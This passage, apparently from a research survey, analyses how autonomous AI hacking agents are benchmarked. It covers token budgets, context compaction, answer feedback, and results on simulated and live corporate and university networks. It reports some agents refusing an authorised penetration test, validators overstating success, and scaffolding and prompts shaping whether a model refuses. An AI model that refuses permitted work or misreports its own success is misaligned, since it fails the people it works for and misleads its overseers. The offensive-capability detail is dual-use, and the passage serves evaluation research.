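On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had plateaued, probably because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. Mythos Preview had also plateaued, at a high score, partly because a run that completes every step cannot score higher. AISI had found that the earlier Mythos checkpoint was still improving at the same budget. Folkerts and colleagues reported no plateau for any of their models, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes GPT-4o's curve as flattening early. These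 differences may come from the definition of a plateau or from the small number of runs.

The more steeply an agent's success rate rises with its token budget, the more suspicious a reader should be of a scaffold's lead. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. It gains 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a planner system that used four times as many tokens as a plain loop would have to lead by about 11 points just to match the loop at an equal budget.

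This matters more for recent models. AISI found that before November 2025, many models stopped improving early and extra budget rarely changed their results. Extra budget is therefore less likely to explain the gain from D-CIPHER's planner with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, than the same gain with a 2026 model.

Newer models also use fewer tokens to solve tasks. McFadyen and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that, on tasks of average difficulty that they could solve at least twice in five runs, the newest model in the CTF data used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve this reliably, the newest used about 40% as many as the oldest. The same token cap therefore restricts a newer model less.

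A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that when a task takes a human expert ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Planning and memory are supposed to help most on long tasks, so under a fixed cap, a scaffold that only uses fewer tokens could appear to plan better.

The token cap also changes AISI's estimate of the longest task, in expert working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is rough because AISI's longest CTF task in May was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

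### How compaction works

Long runs are possible only because the scaffold can shorten the history. Compaction usually works as follows:

1. After each turn, the scaffold counts the tokens in the history.
2. If the count is above a threshold, the scaffold sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarise it.
3. The scaffold deletes the earlier turns and puts the summary in their place, after the task prompt. Some versions also keep the last few turns word for word.
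4. The loop continues from the shorter history. The next summary will cover this summary as well as the new turns.

Compaction deletes text from the history but does not change the sandbox. Files that the agent saved are still there, but if the summary doesn't mention them, the model may no longer have any record of them.

Because the loop resends its history on every turn, the threshold strongly affects how many turns a given budget allows. Suppose the prompt and summary total 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000. A budget of 50 million tokens then allows about 740 turns and five summaries at the 130,000-token threshold that McFadyen and colleagues used in their main experiment, compared with about 2,750 turns and 109 summaries at a threshold of 30,000.

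The extra turns have a drawback, because each summary could lose information. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular password, the password survives five summaries about 90% of the time but 109 summaries only 11% of the time. The agent might find the password again, but that would take more turns. Two teams that both report "a ReAct agent with 50 million tokens" could therefore have tested quite different agents.

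### Is an agent with compaction still minimal?

A summary is a form of memory because it carries selected findings forward and discards the rest. It also contains a plan if the model is instructed to list untested leads and the best next step. PACEagent's design includes compaction by a second model, so it would be odd to credit compaction as a component there and ignore it in a baseline.

On the other hand, a compacted history is still a running history. The scaffold has no separate store to search and does not select findings for the model. A minimal agent with a shell can also write notes to a file without extra software, so it would still have a form of memory if summaries were banned. Without compaction, a test with a large budget mostly measures the size of the context window, because the run has to stop when the window is full.

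It seems reasonable to count an agent as minimal if its compaction uses only a general instruction to summarise, with nothing specific to hacking. It is more useful to give both agents in a comparison the same compaction. The ablation of PentestGPT V2 did not do this, since its raw shell loop dropped old turns.

It is unknown how much compaction contributes to the high scores on long runs. McFadyen and colleagues used it in every run of their main experiment, so they have no runs without it for comparison. AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

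### Telling the agent whether its answer is right

The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues contains no hacking tasks, but unlike the reused CTF and range data, it includes runs with and without feedback on submissions. Comparing these runs can show the effect of feedback on the experiment's five benchmarks.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the gains were 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to eventual success, though the mathematics benchmark had only 12 tasks.

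Feedback can raise a score without making the model better at the subject. If a model considers four answers equally likely and one of them is correct, it has a 25% chance of being right with one submission. With four submissions and feedback on each, it is certain to find the correct answer by elimination. Feedback also ends the run once the model submits a correct answer, before it can switch to a wrong one.

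The scoring gave the agent some help even in runs without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, although the agent did not know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on the medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

These gains probably don't carry over directly to CTF tasks, because a flag is usually too long to guess. Feedback still helps an agent that has found a decoy, such as the dummy flag in the Cybench task described earlier, because the agent learns that it has to continue. The CTF data contain only runs with feedback, so the size of this effect is unknown. A comparison of scaffolds should give both the same feedback. If only the new system learns whether its flags are correct, some of its lead may come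 from that feedback rather than the scaffold.

Feedback also affects whether an agent can use a large budget. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept giving the same answer, so a higher token cap would have changed few of those results. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks resemble hacking more closely, about a third of the runs used up the token budget.

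### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million each on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They counted a task as solved in the short runs if the agent solved it in any of the ten.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
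| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Short runs helped most on the two sets of questions that involve no tools. On the benchmarks where the agent works in a sandbox, they helped only slightly, and only when the total budget was near the maximum. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before the agent could make progress. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs.

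For hacking, whether it is better to allow more tokens per attempt or more attempts seems to depend on the length of the task. In the extreme case of The Last Ones, no model that AISI tested would have completed the task in ten runs of 10 million tokens, but the first Mythos checkpoint completed it in three of its ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each. On the much shorter XBOW tasks, a second Codex pass with GPT-5 solved 11 tasks that the first had missed.

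To choose between one long run and many short ones, an evaluator needs results for each task, not just average success rates. In AISI's example, the success rate is 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 short runs, which together could solve anywhere from 5% of the tasks, if the same ones succeed every time, to about 72%, if every task has the same 5% chance in each run.

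Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The approach with the lowest cost per success can differ from the one that solves the most tasks. If every run in AISI's example used its whole budget, the short runs would need 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million, but the long runs might still be the only way to solve the hardest tasks. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success on difficult tasks first fell as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed, and then rose as failing runs continued for longer.

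### Tokens, dollars and hours

Two scaffolds with the same token budget may cost different amounts to run. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Providers also discount repeated text, which benefits a plain loop because it resends almost the same history on every turn. The discount is less useful for a planner that starts a new conversation for each subtask, or for a loop that has just replaced its history with a summary.

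Caps are also a poor guide to typical spending. Under its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and spent from under $1 on an easy task to nearly $100 on the hardest. An evaluator who wants to compare scaffolds at equal cost therefore has to record the cost of each run.

Time may limit some attackers more than tokens do. Five coordinated agents working at once could use as many tokens as a plain loop and finish much sooner, which would matter if defenders were likely to notice the attack within hours. A plain loop can also run as five separate copies, so a fair test of speed would compare the coordinated agents with those copies.

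## Tests on simulated and live networks

Most of the tasks described so far involve a single target. Attacking a network of many machines takes much longer, and an attacker may find a password in the first hour that only becomes useful in the sixth. The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

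A long attack is also hard for an agent that recovers badly from failure. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent gets each right 90% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the agent notices each failure and makes one independent second attempt, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. The second attempt only helps if it differs from the first in a way that matters, since repeating a method that can't work uses up the budget.

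A test on a network should therefore show the value of planners and memory stores more clearly than a short web task, and it is also closer to a real intrusion. The speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticises CTF tasks because they lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

### Cochise and mini-SWE-agent on a Windows network

Happe and Cito built Cochise, a 630-line agent for attacking networks. Its planner keeps state throughout the run and gives each task to a new executor, which returns only a summary. The executor is a ReAct agent that stops when it judges the task finished or reaches its turn limit.

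Starting each executor afresh stops one executor's mistaken reasoning from misleading the next, unless the mistake gets into the summary or the shared store of findings. But the network doesn't reset, so if an executor crashes a service or locks an account, later executors have to work around the damage and may not know what caused it.

Happe and Cito tested Cochise on GOAD, the simulated Windows network that Deng and colleagues also used. Its five servers belong to three domains, which are groups of machines and accounts under common administration. The agent starts with control of a Linux machine inside the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. Happe and Cito ran the agent five times with each model.

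| Model | Runs that took all three domains | Accounts compromised per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 5 | 15.8 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 37.8 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

Both models took at least one domain in every run. Opus compromised accounts more than twice as fast, at nearly seven times the cost per account. The account counts overstate the number of separate successes, because an agent that controls a domain's central server can get many accounts at once. Each model took the whole network in three of five runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, so it does not show that the two models are equally good at taking the whole network.

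In the pilot runs described earlier, mini-SWE-agent gained only an initial foothold on the same network. Happe and Cito decline to generalise from one scaffold with one model at one point in time. They do not report the pilot's model name, budget or number of runs.

They are right to be cautious, because mini-SWE-agent may have failed because it lacked context compaction rather than because it lacked a planner. The comparison would also be statistically weak. If mini-SWE-agent had failed in all of five runs and Cochise had succeeded in three of five, Fisher's exact test, which compares success rates between two separate groups of runs, would give a p-value of 0.17.

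Happe and Cito also conclude that a planner is not strictly necessary for successful attacks on GOAD, because mini-SWE-agent managed the initial exploitation without one. That is true of the first foothold, but the pilot gives no reason to think that a single loop could have compromised all three domains.

Deng and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison on GOAD when they built PentestGPT V2 up from a raw shell loop. The loop alone compromised two machines. Tree search and memory each added one more, while better tools added none. But on the short XBOW tasks, better tools had given the largest single gain. This is consistent with planning and memory mattering more on networks, although the whole difference on GOAD is two machines.

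GOAD may not be useful for such tests much longer. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company and note that a target this easy leaves little room to measure further progress.

### Letting software write the commands

Incalmo, a framework for attacks on several machines, lets the model state a high-level intention, which an abstraction layer turns into commands. Happe and Cito cite Incalmo's results among earlier findings that such layers improve smaller models' performance on networks. Their summary of this work is brief, but the effect is plausible because small models make more mistakes in their commands and so gain more from software that writes them correctly.

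Whether this help belongs in a score depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) call the layer MHBench, after its benchmark. They object that it hides failed commands and the agent's efforts to recover from them, which they consider a main cause of failure in real attacks. With the layer, a score reflects the model's choice of what to do next and the skill programmers built into the layer, whereas a minimal agent relies on the model for both the choices and the skill to carry them out. An evaluator could estimate how many of a model's failures come from the commands by running it both with the layer and as a minimal agent.

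Mamun and colleagues built a system without such a layer, though it has plenty of other structure. An orchestrator plans the attack and keeps a memory, an executor runs the commands on a Windows network, and a validator decides whether each task has succeeded. They compared three modes of planning:

- an expert supplies the ordered subtasks and the criteria for success
- the model receives the objective and writes its own subtasks and criteria
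- the model starts from the objective and what it can observe, and works out the intermediate goals as it goes

In preliminary results, the models completed more tasks with the expert's plan but still failed often in every mode. Mamun and colleagues mostly blame faulty commands, an unstable environment, and errors in tracking logins and the state of the attack.

So a good plan helps, but the test probably overstates what a planning component could add. The expert had already solved both scenarios by hand and knew the networks' weak points when writing the plans, but a planner inside an agent has to discover them first.

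### Where multi-stage attacks get stuck

Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, used the same system to look for the cause of stalled progress. For each combination of model, scenario and planning mode, they selected the run that got furthest. Five language models then read the full record, and each chose one main cause. The most relevant categories were:

- **Planning:** the strategy was incomplete, badly ordered or based on an unchecked assumption.
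- **Execution:** the strategy could have worked, but the agent carried it out wrongly, for instance on the wrong machine.
- **Reading the state:** the agent had a false belief about what had succeeded or what it possessed.
- **Recovery:** the agent had useful evidence of a failure but didn't change its approach.

The judges could also blame the validator or the surrounding framework. The table covers GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It shows the most common diagnoses, with the number of models in brackets. The last cell has only three models because a safety filter blocked a request, which left one panel of judges incomplete.

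| Source of the plan | Simpler scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Execution (3), tie between execution and planning (1) | Planning (2), recovery (1), tie between planning and recovery (1) |
| Model working autonomously | Planning (2), recovery (1), tie between planning and validation (1) | Planning (3) |

When the models worked autonomously, planning was the sole leading diagnosis in five of the seven complete panels. In the simpler scenario, the expert's plan seems to have removed this obstacle, and the models then mostly struggled to carry out the plan. Misreading the state was never the leading diagnosis, but it overlaps with the other categories. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a login works will also plan badly from then on.

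The harder scenario doesn't fit this account. The judges often blamed planning even when the expert had supplied the subtasks, possibly because the model still had to plan how to complete each one. When the four models wrote their own subtasks, the judges blamed execution most often for three models, and execution and planning equally often for the fourth. No model given the expert's plan reached the last three of its ten subtasks.

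Some of the diagnoses rest on only two votes out of five, and nobody checked them against human judgments. Lohrasbi and colleagues looked only at the best run in each setting, so they cannot say how common each problem is, and they do not claim to have shown causes. Every run had a planner, a memory and a validator, so the results indicate what still goes wrong with those components in place. A plain loop might have the same problems or worse ones.

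The validators seem to overstate success when the evidence is incomplete. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how cautious their explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 when a validator reported failure and 0.70 when it reported success, though these ratings don't measure how often the verdicts were right. The validator in each run used the same model as the agent that planned the attack, so it could easily share that agent's mistaken assumptions. The runner catches a false success in a CTF task because the flag doesn't match, but one in the middle of a network attack can mislead the agent in every later step.

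### ARTEMIS on a live university network

The designers of a simulated network choose which weaknesses it contains. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a university's working computer science networks, with its permission. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each professional received $2,000 and committed to at least ten hours of work. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while university staff watched the network for problems.

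Lin and colleagues also introduced a scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and assigns work to sub-agents, whose prompts are written for each task. A triage component tries to reproduce each reported weakness before submission. When a session grows long, the software summarises progress, clears the context and resumes. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and about three on average.

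For each finding, the score adds technical complexity and severity. Complexity has two parts, D for the difficulty of detecting the weakness and E for the difficulty of exploiting it:

score if exploited = D + E + W

score if only verified = D − 0.2E + W.

W is the severity weight, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. A critical weakness with D = 5 and E = 5 would earn 18 points if the participant exploited it, but 12 if they only confirmed it existed. The formula favours a few difficult attacks over a long list of easy findings.

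The table gives the results for the agents that found anything, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring professionals. The ranking covers 15 entries.

| Participant | Model | Valid findings | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | – | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, version A2 | Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents, five models for the supervisor | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, version A1 | GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
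| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | – | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

Lin and colleagues count six existing agents, including two versions of CyAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built for Cybench. Three of the six found nothing. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA with GPT-5 refused the task, and Incalmo with GPT-5 stalled in early reconnaissance. Lin and colleagues attribute the stall to Incalmo's rigid task graph. If they are right, the structure that helps a small model on a familiar kind of network can hinder a larger model on a network the structure's designers didn't anticipate.

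A2 beat nine of the ten professionals, the paper's headline result, and A1 beat five. A2 would come third instead of second by a simple count of valid findings, because two professionals found 13 each. The top professional had studied the network from outside before receiving a test machine.

Three of the scores come from GPT-5 running in different scaffolds, which is the closest the study comes to isolating the scaffold's effect. A1 led Codex by 14.6 points and CyAgent by 33.8. The gap between A1 and Codex is equivalent to two valid findings, and each was run only once. Codex led CyAgent by 19.2 points, so switching between these two single-agent scaffolds changed the score more than switching from Codex to ARTEMIS.

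The agents also ran for very different lengths of time. Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours and scored the first ten. The other scaffolds ran until they signalled that they had finished. Codex took less than 20 minutes and CyAgent just under two hours. Codex earned 73% of A1's score in about a thirtieth of the time. A short program could have restarted Codex with its earlier findings and an instruction to look for something else. Further runs might have found mostly the same weaknesses, but without that test, A1's lead could be due entirely to its longer running time.

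CyAgent may also have scored low because it kept too little of its history. In the original Cybench experiments, the agent's context contained only its opening prompt and the last three turns. If Lin and colleagues used a version with the same limit, a running history with compaction might have helped a good deal on a network of this size.

The model seems to have mattered at least as much as the scaffold. A2 finished 42 points above A1 using the same scaffold with different models, a larger gap than between any two GPT-5 agents. A2 used a mixture of models, so part of its advantage could come from combining them.

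On Cybench, where the tasks are much shorter, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%, consistent with 18 and 17 tasks out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance and say that they did not expect ARTEMIS to help much on single-machine tasks. On the university network, by contrast, A1 scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent. This supports the idea that scaffolds matter more in long attacks, though the evidence would be stronger if both agents had worked for ten hours.

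The ARTEMIS study also recorded false reports, which makes it a rare test of validation. Five of A1's 11 submissions were invalid, compared with three of Codex's seven, and eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. So ARTEMIS, which has a triage component, did not have a visibly lower rate of false reports than Codex, which has none. But the numbers are very small, and A1 might have done worse without triage.

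The refusals are harder to interpret. A1 and MAPTA both used GPT-5, but only MAPTA refused. Lin and colleagues conclude that scaffolding and prompts determine whether a model refuses. However, MAPTA and Incalmo accepted only a description of the targets, while the other scaffolds all received the same instructions. Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero because of refusals, so their scores do not measure how much either scaffold helps a model that does not refuse.

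### AISI's Zero Energy range

In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two models had solved its hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

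The fictional company does sensitive research and administers its corporate, management and research systems separately. Help Net Security reports that the models started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login details for its domains. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain. The table takes its time and cost figures from Help Net Security and its run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

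| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but they are much stronger evidence of reliability than three successes in five.

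Help Net Security's account of the technical report doesn't identify the scaffold AISI used on Zero Energy, so it is unclear what these results imply for minimal agents. AISI used a standard ReAct loop on The Last Ones. If it used a similar loop on Zero Energy, the Astra models carried out a 15-hour attack on a hardened network without a separate planner or memory store, which would be the best evidence yet that a strong model can do this work in a simple scaffold. If the scaffold included those components, the results would not show whether the models needed them.

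AISI treats the results as a minimum and notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore may not show the limit of its ability. But this is AISI's judgment, and the results include no measured gain from a better scaffold.

A misconfigured router in the range also made the task easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines at the network's edge. The models still had no login details, but AISI describes their starting position as "assumed compromise". The results therefore mostly show what the models can do once inside a network, much like the results for Cochise. The error doesn't obviously explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, provided all three ran on the same version of the range. AISI plans to test starting positions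 both inside and outside the network in the next version.

AISI gives several other caveats:

- It disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- One set of Windows security features was switched off because it worked badly with the simulation software.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
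- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems.

The absence of a security team makes the test less realistic and also affects comparisons between scaffolds. When nobody responds, an agent can make hundreds of failed attempts over 15 hours and lose only tokens and time. Against an active defender, a planner that avoids needless attempts could let an agent succeed where it would otherwise be discovered. The network that Lohrasbi and colleagues used had no active defender either. Tests of this kind may therefore understate the value of planning and overstate every agent's ability.

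### How many runs would a fair comparison need?

None of these studies compared a large scaffold with a well-built plain loop on the same network, using the same model, tools and budget, over enough runs for a reliable comparison. A single successful run shows that an attack is possible, but finding a difference between two scaffolds takes many runs.

Suppose a planner system succeeds in 60% of runs and a plain loop in 20%. With ten runs of each, the expected result is 6 successes against 2, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17. With 20 runs of each, the expected result is 12 against 4, and the p-value is about 0.02. Detecting even a difference this large therefore takes roughly 40 runs in total, and detecting a smaller one takes many more.

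The target also has to suit the model. Zero Energy could not show that a planner improves the Astra models' success rate, which is already 100%, but it could show that a planner saves time or tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a more informative model to test there. If it solved the range with a planner but still failed in a plain loop with the same budget, much of the improvement would be due to the planner.

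Tests on a live network are hard to repeat. Lin and colleagues worked with the university to fix the weaknesses that participants found, so a later run would face a different target. Repeated runs on Zero Energy are possible but slow. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median, 40 runs would cost about $6,700 and take 616 hours of run time.

GOAD would be a cheaper place to start. It needs a computer with at least 48 GB of memory and about 190 GB of storage, and Happe and Cito have published their logs for researchers who can't run it. Logs from Cochise can't show what another scaffold would have done, so a comparison would require new runs. With Gemini 3 Flash at $1.75 per hour, 20 ten-hour runs of Cochise and 20 of a plain loop with compaction would cost about $700.
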